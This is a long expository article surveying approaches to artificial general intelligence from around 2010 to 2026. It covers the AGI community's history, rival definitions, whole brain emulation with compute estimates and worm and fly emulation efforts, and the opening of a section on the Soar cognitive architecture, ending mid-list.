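# Candidate technologies for artificial general intelligence: the research programmes of about 2010 and the leading approaches in 2026

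## What researchers meant by artificial general intelligence around 2010

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can learn and perform about the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. Researchers contrast it with narrow AI, a system built for one task or domain that would need reprogramming for another. A chess program is narrow AI however well it plays. AGI is the older ambition, but for some decades few people in the field worked on it directly. Around 2010 those who did formed a small community with its own conferences and journal, and they roughly shared a goal but had little agreement on the technology for reaching it.

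### The retreat to narrow AI

Artificial intelligence is usually dated to 1956, when John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky organised a summer research project at Dartmouth College. Researchers divided early over method. *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences* (2025) recounts that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon tried to reverse-engineer reasoning and problem-solving, while McCulloch and Rosenblatt studied what networks of connected nerve cells could compute. The two groups became the symbolic and connectionist camps.

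The General Problem Solver, a famous early symbolic program, broke a goal such as finishing a puzzle into subgoals, and broke those down again until simple rules of thumb could handle each one. It solved the Towers of Hanoi and puzzles in which letters stand for digits. Pennachin and Goertzel argue in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* that these are not general problems, because the program learned nothing.

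Difficulties of this sort gradually made researchers less ambitious. Pei Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction that he still updates, dates the drift towards special-purpose systems to the 1970s and 1980s. Pennachin and Goertzel complain that by the 2000s people treated work on AGI rather like work on a perpetual motion machine. They consider the comparison unfair because perpetual motion is physically impossible, while no known science rules out AGI.

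Pennachin and Goertzel also doubted most researchers' assumption that solving narrow problems one at a time would eventually solve the problem of general intelligence. They argued that the best way to build one aspect of a mind in isolation is often very different from the best way to build it as part of a whole. If they were right, progress in narrow AI could continue for decades without bringing AGI much closer, and some researchers would need to work on the whole mind directly.

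The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2018) disputes this history. He thinks that the goal of human-level intelligence drew most researchers to AI throughout the field's first sixty years, and that they fell short because the goal is very hard. The two accounts are compatible if one distinguishes what researchers hoped to achieve from what they worked on day to day.

### A name and a community

Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. He meant systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can replace a person in essentially any industrial or military operation. They did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain. This is the earliest use Goertzel knows of, but the field did not get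 the term from Gubrud.

The term "artificial general intelligence" came from a search for a book title. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection under the working title "Real AI", which he knew would annoy people. He asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, proposed "artificial general intelligence". The futurist Ray Kurzweil was already using "strong AI" for much the same idea. Goertzel and Pennachin disliked that label because it implied that everyone else's systems were weak, and because the philosopher John Searle had used it for the thesis that a machine which behaves as if it has a mind really has one. *Essentials of general intelligence* (Voss, 2002), a chapter for the same collection, used "AGI" while the book still had its old title. In the preface to *Artificial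 general intelligence* (2007), Goertzel and Pennachin gave the name to a body of work that, they wrote, had never had one.

By Wang's count, around 40 researchers came to a first workshop in 2006. A yearly conference began in 2008 and a journal in 2009. *CFP* (Bruce Klein, 2007), the call for papers for the first conference, invited papers on every technique then in use and any the organisers had never heard of. That conference, AGI-08 in Memphis, accepted 49 papers. The organisers of AGI-09 (2008) capped attendance at 150.

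AGI-10, held in Lugano in March 2010, had an unusual mixture of people, who used almost no common methods but were drawn together by a shared goal. Richard Sutton, a leading figure in learning from reward, gave the keynote. Marcus Hutter taught a tutorial on his mathematical theory of intelligence, Randal Koene lectured on copying brains, and John Laird presented requirements for a cognitive architecture, a fixed set of memories and processes meant to support all of a mind's tasks. Legg chaired a session in which Jürgen Schmidhuber's group presented work on searching for programs.

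### Rival definitions

It is unclear how far researchers shared even a goal. Mark Waser observed in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Conference on Artificial General Intelligence* (2009) that AGI had no consensus definition, though everyone believed they would recognise it on sight. The examples people argued over ranged from exact simulations of a human brain to systems of unlimited ability. Legg and Hutter had by then collected more than seventy definitions of "intelligence" alone. In their introduction to a 2012 volume on the foundations of the field, Wang and Goertzel treated the precise definition as one of the questions the field had to answer.

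Wang explains the disagreement by saying that everyone took human intelligence as the model but copied a different aspect of it. Researchers who think the brain's structure is essential try to simulate the brain, while those who focus on behaviour try to build a machine that passes for a person in conversation, as Alan Turing's test requires. Others aim to solve hard practical problems, to reproduce a set of mental functions such as memory and planning, or to find a general principle of rational action from which the rest should follow. Wang adds that the best way to reach one of these goals is usually a poor way to reach another. The choice of definition therefore strongly influenced the choice of technology, and some disagreements about method arose because researchers had different goals.

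In 2007, Wang and Goertzel used "general" to describe a system with "the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given proper experience", a definition based on the ability to learn. Critics sometimes took the word to mean a machine that can solve every problem, which no AGI researcher had proposed. A definition based on performance, under which a machine is general once it does what people do, is easier to check, but the two definitions can classify the same machine differently. For example, a machine that knows a great deal but learns slowly may meet only the performance definition.

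Since then, it has become usual to define AGI by performance. OpenAI defines it as a "highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", as quoted in TechRadar's *How Arthur C Clarke predicted the rise of AGI* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind sets a higher standard, the full cognitive range of the human brain, and Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically* reports that he expects AGI within two to three years. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, used a much lower standard when he told an interviewer that AGI had arrived. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026) reports that he meant an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars.

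Huang made the claim again in September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes one attempt at a measure, which divides human cognition into ten domains and scores AI systems on each. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57 percent, with long-term memory among the weakest areas.

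### What AI could do, and what it would have to do

The fullest statement of the community's position, *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012), came out of a workshop at the University of Tennessee in October 2009. It began with the two most celebrated AI systems of the day, both built by IBM, and judged that neither had the common sense of a five-year-old. Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion Garry Kasparov but could do nothing else without substantial reprogramming. Watson had beaten two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in early 2011 but missed a question about Chicago's airports that any frequent flier could have answered. Moving Watson to insurance or call-centre work would have required new programming and people to score the relevant data by hand, which the paper compares to performing brain surgery on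 an employee before each new kind of task.

Adams and colleagues took their goal from Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI. Nilsson had argued in 2005 that real human-level AI would imply the automation of most of the tasks that people do for pay. He required that the automation come from general-purpose systems that can be taught a job, not from a separate program for each occupation. Without this condition, a large enough collection of narrow programs, with a switch to select among them, might qualify. Adams and colleagues worried about the same loophole in their own list of tasks, so they suggested broad families of tasks, many of them tests of learning, instead of specific tasks.

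They also borrowed twelve requirements for an AGI system from Laird and his colleague Robert Wray, with one change. Laird and Wray had asked for a structure that stays fixed across all tasks. The workshop asked only that no one should have to reprogram the system for new tasks, so the system may rebuild itself as it grows. The other requirements include large bodies of diverse knowledge and incremental, online learning, which means the system has to learn from each experience while it works. Laird and Wray had warned that if a design met only some of the requirements, it might be impossible to extend it to the others without breaking the ones it already met.

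The twelve authors then laid out milestones, in an order taken from the mental development of children. A machine might learn to play video games it had never seen, cope with a preschool, work through the grade-school reading curriculum, understand stories and scenes, attend a high-school class, and make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. The last milestone was Nilsson's employment test. The authors could agree on these milestones, but they deliberately set out no specific route from one to the next, because any fixed order would have favoured somebody's programme. Researchers in robotics and neural networks expected a machine to master seeing and moving before language, while those who worked with logic expected to start from language and inference.

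Adams and colleagues proposed that a system performing well on tasks from half of their competency areas would justify a claim to very substantial progress, but they admitted that this was a rough gauge. Goertzel (2014) later surveyed the field and found that measures of partial progress were still controversial. Without agreed measures, an outsider could not easily tell whether a programme was advancing slowly or had stopped.

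### Networks, training, reward, search and speed

A handful of technical ideas recur in all the programmes.

An artificial neural network is a large formula made of simple units that borrow loosely from nerve cells. Each unit takes some numbers x₁, x₂, … xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and passes the sum through a fixed function f:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

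The outputs of one layer of units become the inputs of the next. The first layer may receive the brightness of each dot in a photograph, and the last may give the probability that the photograph shows a cat.

Programmers find a network's weights through training instead of writing them by hand. They give the network an example, measure the error in its answer, calculate whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower that error, and move each weight a little in the direction that lowers it. Over millions of examples, these small corrections can turn random weights into useful ones.

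Often nobody can give a system the right answer, only judge how well it did. A reward is such a judgement expressed as a number, and a system that learns from rewards tries to collect as much reward as possible over time. In Adams and colleagues' video-game milestone, the reward is the game's score. Learning from rewards is difficult because a reward may arrive long after the action that earned it, so the system has to work out which of its many earlier actions deserve credit.

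Search means trying out possibilities and keeping the best. The computing time it needs grows very quickly. If a game offers 30 moves at every turn, there are 30¹⁰, or about 590 trillion, ways to play the next ten turns. A machine that examines a billion of them each second needs almost a week, and looking one turn further ahead takes nearly seven months. Practical programs therefore rely on heuristics, which are rules of thumb for discarding most possibilities without examining them.

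Computing speed is the number of elementary operations, such as additions or multiplications, that a machine completes per second. A petaflop machine performs 10¹⁵ of them and an exaflop machine 10¹⁸. Multiplying speed by running time gives total computation, so a petaflop machine performs about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations in a day. Speed determines whether a finished system can respond to events as they happen, while the cost of training it depends on total computation.

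### The competing approaches

The sharpest division was between copying a brain and designing an intelligent system. Whole brain emulation would scan a particular brain in detail and reproduce its function in software, without anyone having to understand intelligence first. All the other approaches were de novo AI, which people design. Builders of cognitive architectures, such as Laird with his system Soar, wanted a fixed set of mental mechanisms to which they could add knowledge, while Goertzel favoured an integrative design that combines several AI methods in one system. Hutter began from mathematics and defined AIXI, an optimal agent that no computer can run, so others looked for workable approximations. Designers of hierarchical temporal memory imitated the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. The Cyc project employed people to type in common sense as logical statements. Watson drew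 its answers largely from text. Deep learning researchers trained neural networks with many layers. Pennachin and Goertzel gave their own integrative approach "an excellent chance", but conceded that researchers' intuitions about their own projects are highly chancy and that AGI might come from methods not covered in their book.

### Robots that learn like children

Some researchers held that a mind needs a body. People acquire their intelligence by acting on the physical world, and on this view a machine should do the same. It would first learn to reach and grasp, then to handle tools, and then to attach words to things it had already dealt with. J. Storrs Hall argued for this approach at the 2009 conference, saying that robotics tests researchers' ideas because their systems have to cope with the real world, and that it leads them to retrace the path by which evolution and development produced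 intelligence.

Wang replied at the same meeting with a paper on whether a laptop has a body. He argued that whether a system is embodied depends on its relation to its environment and can't be decided from its hardware. If he is right, being a robot does not give a system a stronger claim to embodiment, and a program that learns from its experience in its own environment may also be embodied.

The practical problems of giving a system a body were more serious than the philosophical ones. Adams and colleagues regretted that nearly every project with a body had built it in a unique and incompatible form, so researchers could not repeat each other's experiments. RoboCup, a robot football league with standard hardware, was an exception, but football is too narrow a task to test general intelligence. Their coffee-making milestone, which they took from a remark by Steve Wozniak of Apple, requires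 a robot to knock at an unfamiliar house, explain itself, find the kitchen and the coffee, cope with whatever pot it finds, and serve the coffee in another room. Most ten-year-olds could do this after a week of practice in different homes, but no robot could in 2012. Adams and colleagues were willing to let other projects fake sight and movement for the time being, even with a hidden human helper, so that work on the rest of the mind did not have to wait for robotics.

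### Evolving a mind

Evolutionary methods imitate natural selection. The programmer generates a population of random candidates, which may be programs or neural networks, scores each one on a task, discards the worst, and makes new candidates by altering and recombining the best. After many generations the survivors may do something that nobody designed. The approach is attractive for AGI because natural evolution is the only process known to have produced general intelligence. It also needs only a score for each candidate, but that score gives little guidance about which of the candidate's thousands of parts to change. The training procedure for neural networks, by contrast, calculates a correction for every weight.

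Pennachin and Goertzel found no ambitious AGI project that relied on evolutionary programming alone, though several used it as a component. They were even less optimistic about artificial life, which tries to evolve whole digital creatures in a simulated world. It had remained "a dream and a vision", and Tom Ray's Network Tierra, one of the better-known efforts, seemed to have stalled at simple multicellular organisms.

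At the 2009 conference, Hugo de Garis and colleagues described the China-Brain Project, which had a budget of 10.5 million renminbi for 2008 to 2011. They planned to evolve between 10,000 and 50,000 small neural networks, one at a time, on chips with reconfigurable circuits, and then connect them into an artificial brain. Evolving a module for a set task is manageable, but it doesn't ensure that thousands of separately evolved modules will work together as a mind. The human designers would still have to solve that problem, which is the hardest part of the plan.

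Evolutionary search is still used in 2026, mostly in the supporting role that Pennachin and Goertzel described. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger (2026) use it to find short programs that solve the puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning about unfamiliar patterns. Without any neural network, their system solved 13.33 percent of the public puzzles, using about 30 seconds of ordinary processor time per puzzle. Combined with the neural network that had won the previous year's contest, it reached 31.53 percent on the contest's leaderboard. Case and Danger present the system as a proof of concept and do not propose that the field give up neural networks.

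## Whole brain emulation: copying a human brain into software

An accurate whole brain emulation (WBE), a software copy of a human brain, would be an AGI almost by definition, because it could learn and do whatever the original person could. Its builders would have to know how neurons behave and which ones connect, and copying these accurately would reproduce the person's intelligence.

The fullest plan for making such a copy came from the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, turned the discussions of a 2007 workshop into a roadmap, which they presented as a first draft. They distinguished an emulation from a simulation. A simulation reproduces what a system does, while an emulation also reproduces the internal process that makes the system do it. Suppose that a brain is in state x(t) at time t, receives input I and produces output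 O:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t))

A program simulates a brain if, given a matching starting state and the same inputs, it produces the same outputs to within some tolerance. It emulates the brain only if it also follows the brain's rule, f, for getting from one state to the next, apart from how it labels the states. Brains are probably chaotic, so small differences grow and no copy would track the original indefinitely. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore required only that an emulation behave as the original might have done with the same noise.

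*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would either remember or say that it could not.

The roadmap's central assumption is scale separation, the idea that below some level of detail, the brain's workings matter only through their overall effect. A programmer can ignore the individual electrons in a chip because the chip's logic does not depend on them. In a turbulent fluid, small eddies keep affecting large ones, so nobody can predict the large ones without tracking the small ones. Sandberg and Bostrom conceded that emulation may be infeasible if brains resemble turbulence in this respect.

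### From a dead brain to a running program

The method starts by destroying the brain. Technicians would fix the tissue chemically after death, embed it in resin and stain its membranes with heavy metals so that they show up under an electron microscope. A prototype machine at Harvard had recently automated the slicing by turning a block of tissue against a diamond knife, like wood on a lathe, and collecting the slices on a long tape.

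The microscope then has to resolve the thinnest branches of neurons, which are about 50 nanometres across. The workshop settled on slices 50 nanometres thick, with an image point every 5 nanometres. A human brain at this resolution contains about 1.1 × 10²¹ points. A microscope of the time recorded roughly a million points per second and would have needed about 200 years to image ten cubic millimetres. Sandberg and Bostrom imagined 1,000 improved slicing machines and 1,000 microscopes with 1,000 beams each. With this equipment, the slicing would take three and a half years and the imaging a little under four, provided that only a tenth of the tissue needed full resolution.

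Next, software aligns the images, repairs damaged sections, traces each neuron from slice to slice and marks its synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. People were still doing much of this by hand, at one to two hours per cubic micrometre. A cubic millimetre would take at least a billion hours at that rate.

The resulting wiring diagram, or connectome, shows the connections but not how strongly each synapse acts or how each neuron responds. Synapses with a thick layer on the receiving side mostly excite the next neuron, and those with a thin layer mostly inhibit it. But some synapses that are silent because they lack a particular receptor look the same as active ones in an electron micrograph. Sandberg and Bostrom listed inferring function from appearance among the major unresolved issues, and suggested additional chemical staining to detect what the electron microscope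 misses.

Finally, a computer loads the model and updates every neuron in small time steps. A simulated body turns the brain's motor signals into movement in a simulated environment and sends back signals for sight, touch and posture. The roadmap treats simulating the body and environment as one of the easier parts. Even a convincing environment would need only several hundred trillion operations per second, a tiny share of the total computation.

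### Levels of detail and the computers they need

The roadmap distinguishes eleven levels of detail, from a few abstract mental modules at level 1 to quantum interactions at level 11. A coarser model needs less computing power, but its builders need to understand the brain better, because they have to work out what each simplified part does. In an informal poll, most workshop participants thought that emulation would require a level between 4 and 6. The table gives Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates of the memory and processing power needed to run a human brain in real time, and the years in which they expected $1 million to buy enough of each.

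| Level | What the model tracks | Operations per second | Memory (terabytes) | Year for memory | Year for processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4: spiking network | The firing of each neuron and the state of each synapse | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 | 2019 | 2019 or 2042 |
| 5: electrophysiology | Also voltages, currents and ion channels in many compartments of each neuron | 10²² | 10,000 | 2019 | 2033 or 2068 |
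| 6: metabolites | Also the concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters in each compartment | 10²⁵ | 1,000,000 | 2029 | 2044 or 2087 |

The earlier processing date comes from extrapolating the price trend of supercomputers, and the later one from the slower trend of ordinary computers. A billion-dollar project could bring the earlier date forward by 11 years and the later one by 19.

The figure of 10¹⁸ for the spiking network looks like an error. The roadmap assumes 10¹⁵ connections, ten operations per connection at each time step, and a thousand time steps per second, which gives 10¹⁹ operations per second. Under the roadmap's price trends, a tenfold increase in the computation required delays the date by about four to six years.

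A simpler way to estimate the brain's computing needs is to count signals. Bostrom had done this in 1998, assuming 100 billion neurons with 5,000 synapses each, a firing rate of 100 times per second and 5 bits of information per signal:

10¹¹ neurons × 5 × 10³ synapses = 5 × 10¹⁴ synapses

5 × 10¹⁴ synapses × 100 signals per second = 5 × 10¹⁶ signals per second

5 × 10¹⁶ signals per second × 5 bits = 2.5 × 10¹⁷ bits per second

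The roadmap records this as 10¹⁷ operations per second. Robert Freitas had used the same method with 10 billion neurons, 1,000 synapses each and 10 signals per second, and got 10¹⁴ bits per second. The answers differ by a factor of a thousand or more, although neither set of inputs was absurd. Estimates for detailed models differ even more. An appendix to the roadmap estimates that a compartment model of the whole brain would need 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, allowing 1,200 operations per second for each compartment. The table's figure of 10²² comes from allowing about 1,200 operations per compartment at each of 10,000 time steps per second.

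Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if electrophysiological detail is enough, human emulation should be possible before mid-century, with simple mammals one or two decades earlier. They expected computing power and the money for large scanning facilities to hold it back. They thought that inferring function from scans would need "a research push", while models of neurons would improve in the normal course of research.

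### The simulations of the time

Neuroscientists were already running large simulations, though none copied a particular brain. Henry Markram's Blue Brain Project in Lausanne was modelling a single cortical column, a small piece of cortex with about 10,000 neurons. The simulated neurons had realistic branching shapes and were connected by 100 million synapses, and the model ran on a supercomputer with 8,000 processors. Other groups simulated more neurons in less detail. The largest network of fairly detailed neurons that Sandberg and Bostrom found had 22 million, each divided into six compartments, and took 5,942 seconds to simulate one second of activity.

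Eugene Izhikevich had simulated a much larger network in 2005, with 100 billion neurons and 10¹⁵ synapses, about as many as a human brain has. His 27 ordinary processors took 50 days to simulate one second of activity. They could not store that many connections, so the program generated each one as needed. Because the program invented the connections, the method is of little use for copying a real brain.

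In November 2009, an IBM group led by Dharmendra Modha announced a cortical simulation with about 1.6 billion neurons and nearly 9 trillion synapses, which IBM compared in scale to a cat's cortex. It used one of the world's largest supercomputers and still ran hundreds of times slower than a living brain. The announcement led to a public dispute over size and accuracy. Markram protested to IBM that the simulated neurons were only points, without the branches and ion channels of real cells, and that connecting many of them did not amount to simulating a cat's brain.

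He was right about what a neuron count can show, but his own model was not a copy of a brain either. Sandberg and Bostrom noted that the large models of the time did not take their details from scans, and varied their neurons by drawing properties at random from preset distributions. Blue Brain had more biological detail than IBM's network, but neither could have reproduced what a particular animal had learned.

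In 2013 the European Union chose Markram's Human Brain Project as a ten-year flagship with a planned budget of about a billion euros. The following year, hundreds of neuroscientists objected to its aims and management, and the project then put more of its effort into shared tools and data for brain research. It ended in 2023 without having simulated a human brain.

### Sandberg's forecast

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to turn the roadmap into a probability distribution. A Monte Carlo model draws its uncertain quantities at random many times and counts how the results fall. In his, emulation arrives when the slowest of three requirements does:

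arrival = the latest of (hardware, scanning, neuroscience)

The hardware date depends on three randomly drawn inputs. The first is the level of detail that emulation needs, with the distribution centred on electrophysiology. The second is a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion. The third is a future path for computer prices, drawn from curves that he fitted to historical data and that eventually flatten out. For scanning, he assumed that a serious effort would begin within the next 30 years and succeed about a decade later, give or take ten years. He assumed that work on interpreting the scans would begin at the same time, but that its duration would vary much more, with a standard deviation of 30 years.

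Over 100,000 runs, the median arrival date was 2064. Half of the dates fell between 2053 and 2080, and only 2.4 percent fell before 2040. These dates apply only if emulation arrives. In a fifth of the runs, computers never became good enough. Sandberg also assumed that the problem of interpreting scans can be solved.

Hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56 percent of the scenarios, neuroscience in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent. But when Sandberg fitted the price curves to a different set of historical data, neuroscience became the most common bottleneck, at 51 percent, and hardware fell to 32 percent. The median date hardly moved, to 2059. The model therefore doesn't establish which requirement would hold emulation back, and Sandberg acknowledged that it mostly combines his own guesses. It is more useful for showing how the bottleneck affects the amount of warning people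 would have. If hardware is last, smaller animals' brains are emulated first and people have years of warning. If neuroscience is last, a breakthrough may come after a long period of little apparent progress, when computers can already run many copies.

### The worm

The best test of these forecasts is the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, for which hardware and scanning are no longer obstacles. It is a millimetre long and has about 300 neurons. Researchers published its wiring diagram in 1986, after some 15 years of work tracing neurons through printed micrographs with coloured pens. The diagram combined several worms, but this mattered less than it would in a mammal because the neurons are very similar from worm to worm. Sandberg and Bostrom made emulating a worm, or another animal with a fixed set of neurons, an early milestone before insects, mice and people.

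OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, set out to simulate a whole worm, from its ion channels to its movements. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the model can crawl but cannot yet find food by smell, seek a preferred temperature or learn, all of which the real worm does. The model's neurons drive its muscles but receive no information from its body. Direct electrical measurements exist for only a few of the worm's ion channels, so the modellers took the remaining values from related channels in other species. A newer model, BAAIWorm (2024), connects the senses, neurons and body in a loop and reproduces the worm's zigzag movement towards an attractive substance.

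A 2023 experiment helps explain why a good wiring diagram has not been enough. Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time and recorded how the others responded, across 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often travelled differently from predictions based on the wiring. Neurons also communicate by releasing chemicals that spread beyond the synapses, and a connectome does not directly record these signals. The worm has more than 300 small signalling proteins of this kind.

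No one has recorded the activity of all the worm's neurons either. The best recordings cover about half of them, for minutes at a time. Zanichelli and colleagues blame the slow progress on a lack of such data and on the small, scattered groups doing the work. They estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. A larger effort might have got further, but it would have needed new measurements of living worms more than faster computers or sharper microscopes.

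### The fly

Work on fruit flies has been more encouraging. In 2024 the FlyWire project published the first complete connectome of an adult fly's brain. Software traced the neurons automatically, and people then spent 33 person-years correcting its mistakes (Mineault, 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*).

Philip Shiu and colleagues turned this map into a working model in the same year, using about the simplest method available. They treated each of more than 125,000 neurons as an identical unit that adds up incoming signals, gradually leaks the total away, and fires when it crosses a threshold. They set the strength of each connection by counting synapses:

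strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i = k × Aᵢⱼ

Here Aᵢⱼ is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i, with a minus sign if j inhibits other neurons, and k is a single constant for the whole brain, found by trial and error. The model ignores differences between real neurons in threshold, delay and electrical properties, and between real synapses in strength. Surprisingly, it still correctly predicted how circuits for feeding and grooming respond when particular sensory neurons fire, so at least some of the fly's behaviour follows from its wiring.

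Mineault gives a reason why this may not extend to larger animals. Brains vary little from one fly to another, and their wiring determines much of what their circuits do. In the mammalian cortex, much more depends on learning. A mouse or human brain may therefore be harder to reconstruct from a connectome than a fly brain, even apart from the number of neurons.

In March 2026 a startup, Eon Systems, announced that it had connected an emulated fly brain to a simulated body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* describes a model of the fly's brain controlling a virtual insect in a physics engine. Eon's video showed the insect walking, grooming itself and looking for food. The brain model was the one Shiu's team had published in 2024. The new part was the connection between brain and body, which Eon had not released, so other researchers could not check how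 much of the movement came from the connectome and how much from the software around it.

Outside specialists objected to the claim that Eon had uploaded a fly. The neuroscientist Dan Turner-Evans and colleagues pointed out that Eon was running a static map of a fly's brain through a physics engine and had not transferred an individual fly's mind, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *İlk kez bir canlının beyni bilgisayara yüklendi*. Eon's own account was more modest than some of the headlines. Eon said it had not created a digital personality or moved a fly's experience into a computer, according to Holod's *Ученый назвал возможным перенос человеческого сознания в симуляцию* (2026).

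A stricter test proposed in the 2008 roadmap would have been useful here. Researchers would train an insect before scanning it and then check whether the emulation remembered the training. All healthy flies walk and groom, so these behaviours cannot show whether a model has captured anything specific to one fly. The literature also contains a conflict of interest. Habertürk's *Meyve sineğinin beyni sanal ortamda canlandı! Dünyanın ilk tam beyin emülasyonu* identifies Shiu as a senior scientist at Eon, and he co-wrote the 2025 report on the state of the field with four others.

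Excitement rose again later in the year, when the Janelia research campus and Google released a connectome of a male fly's entire central nervous system. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* puts the total at more than 166,000 neurons. The map includes the nerve cord, which carries commands from the brain to the body, so it is much better suited to controlling a simulated fly than a map of the brain alone. Within days or weeks, hobbyists had connected it to video games.

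Mineault looked for the code behind these demonstrations and found that most of them did not work as their audiences supposed. One programmer, whose demonstration shows a fly that appears to play the rhythm game Beat Saber, said that it had overlearned a single song and made little use of what the fly "sees". Others had trained a flexible controller on top of the connectome or adjusted the connectome through training, in which case almost any large network might have done as well. Mineault concluded that "we have not uploaded flies", and he considers a full loop from sensation to movement through an intact connectome an unsolved research problem.

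### Mice, people and what held emulation back

Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain, with its 70 million neurons, within two years. Computing power is unlikely to prevent it. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a fairly simple model of a mouse brain needs about 10¹⁴ operations per second and one to two terabytes of memory. A single modern graphics chip is fast enough but holds only 288 gigabytes, so several would have to share the work and exchange signals quickly. A person has roughly a thousand times as many synapses as a mouse, so a similar model of a human brain would need about 10¹⁷ operations per second and one to two thousand terabytes, which an exaflop machine could manage. Researchers have already run simulations approaching human scale on large clusters, though with simplified neurons and without a real brain's wiring. Hardware is no longer a serious obstacle to emulation at the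 level of spiking neurons, but it will be again if emulation turns out to need to model metabolites or proteins.

Scanning mammalian brains remains a serious obstacle. The largest dense map of mouse brain tissue, published in 2025, covers one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 percent of the brain. It contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million automatically detected synapses, and people have checked only a small fraction of the neurons. A similar map of human cortex covers less than a millionth of the brain, and people have fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

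The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the original worm to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At that rate, a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain about $10 trillion, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace than those of a young fish. Raw images of a human brain would fill more than two billion terabytes. But these are problems of cost and speed, and automated tracing has been making the work cheaper and faster. Preserved tissue also keeps for as long as the imaging takes.

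Function is much harder to measure than structure because it has to be recorded while the tissue is alive. The best recordings from mice follow about a million neurons, around 1 percent of the brain, and physical limits may prevent anyone from recording every neuron individually. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect that researchers will have to infer a mammal's neural activity from its connectome and from chemical labels on its tissue, which they describe as an unsolved problem. Sandberg and Bostrom recognised the difficulty in 2008 but underestimated how far it would hold back emulation of even the smallest animals. Researchers have had the worm's wiring diagram for forty years and have ample computing power for its 300 neurons, but they still have no validated emulation of it.

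Some signs suggest that the inference is possible, at least for particular circuits. Vishwanathan and colleagues (2024) mapped about 3,000 neurons in the brainstem of one young zebrafish and built a very simple model from their connections. The model's predictions of how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position matched recordings from 20 other fish. Another group has recorded more than 70,000 neurons, nearly the whole brain, in a single young zebrafish over two hours, and is now reconstructing the same animal's connectome. Scientists will then be able to build a model from one vertebrate's wiring and compare it, neuron by neuron, with that animal's recorded brain activity.

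## Cognitive architectures: Soar, ACT-R and OpenCog

Builders of cognitive architectures also took the human mind as their model, but they worked from psychology instead of brain scans. They assumed that the mind has enough regularity above the level of neurons for programmers to reproduce its functions with symbols and rules. Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, calls this a key hypothesis of Soar, the system he has worked on for 40 years. If the hypothesis is right, programmers can reproduce those functions without tracing neurons or measuring synapses, but they need a theory of how a mind works, which advocates of emulation hoped to do without.

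### Newell's argument for a unified theory

Allen Newell thought researchers had plenty of theories about parts of the mind but no good way to combine them. For example, Fitts' law predicts how long a person takes to move a pointer to a target from the target's distance and size. Other theories explain why most people think "Without her contributions failed to come in" is ungrammatical, although it is correct. Lehman, Laird and Rosenbloom (1996), in *A Gentle Introduction to Soar, an Architecture for Human Cognition*, report that Newell called these "microtheories". The same mind does the pointing and the reading, so the mechanisms behind both must at least be compatible, but a researcher who studies only one of them never has to check whether they are.

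Newell's remedy was a unified theory of cognition, a single set of mechanisms that could account for all of these findings. He wanted the theory to be a working program, because a program cannot leave out steps that a written theory might skip. Around 1980 he began Soar with two of his students, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom. They also had an engineering goal, and *Soar* (Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom, 1986) describes the ultimate aim of such work as the foundation for a system capable of general intelligent behaviour.

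Langley (2017), in *Progress and Challenges in Research on Cognitive Architectures*, compares an architecture to the floors, rooms and doors of a building, as opposed to its furniture and occupants. Lehman and colleagues summarise the relationship in a formula:

behaviour = architecture × content

The content is the system's knowledge, and an architecture does nothing without it. This division appealed to AGI researchers because they could design the architecture once, then use it for flying a plane or holding a conversation. But somebody would have to supply the knowledge, or the system would have to learn it.

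### One decision in Soar

Lehman and colleagues illustrate Soar with a baseball pitcher who has to choose a pitch. Soar's long-term memory contains if-then rules, and its working memory describes the current situation. The rules propose operators, which are possible actions, either physical or mental. In the version of Soar that they describe, the decision goes as follows:

1. Perception adds to working memory that a new batter has arrived, that he is left-handed and that it is windy.
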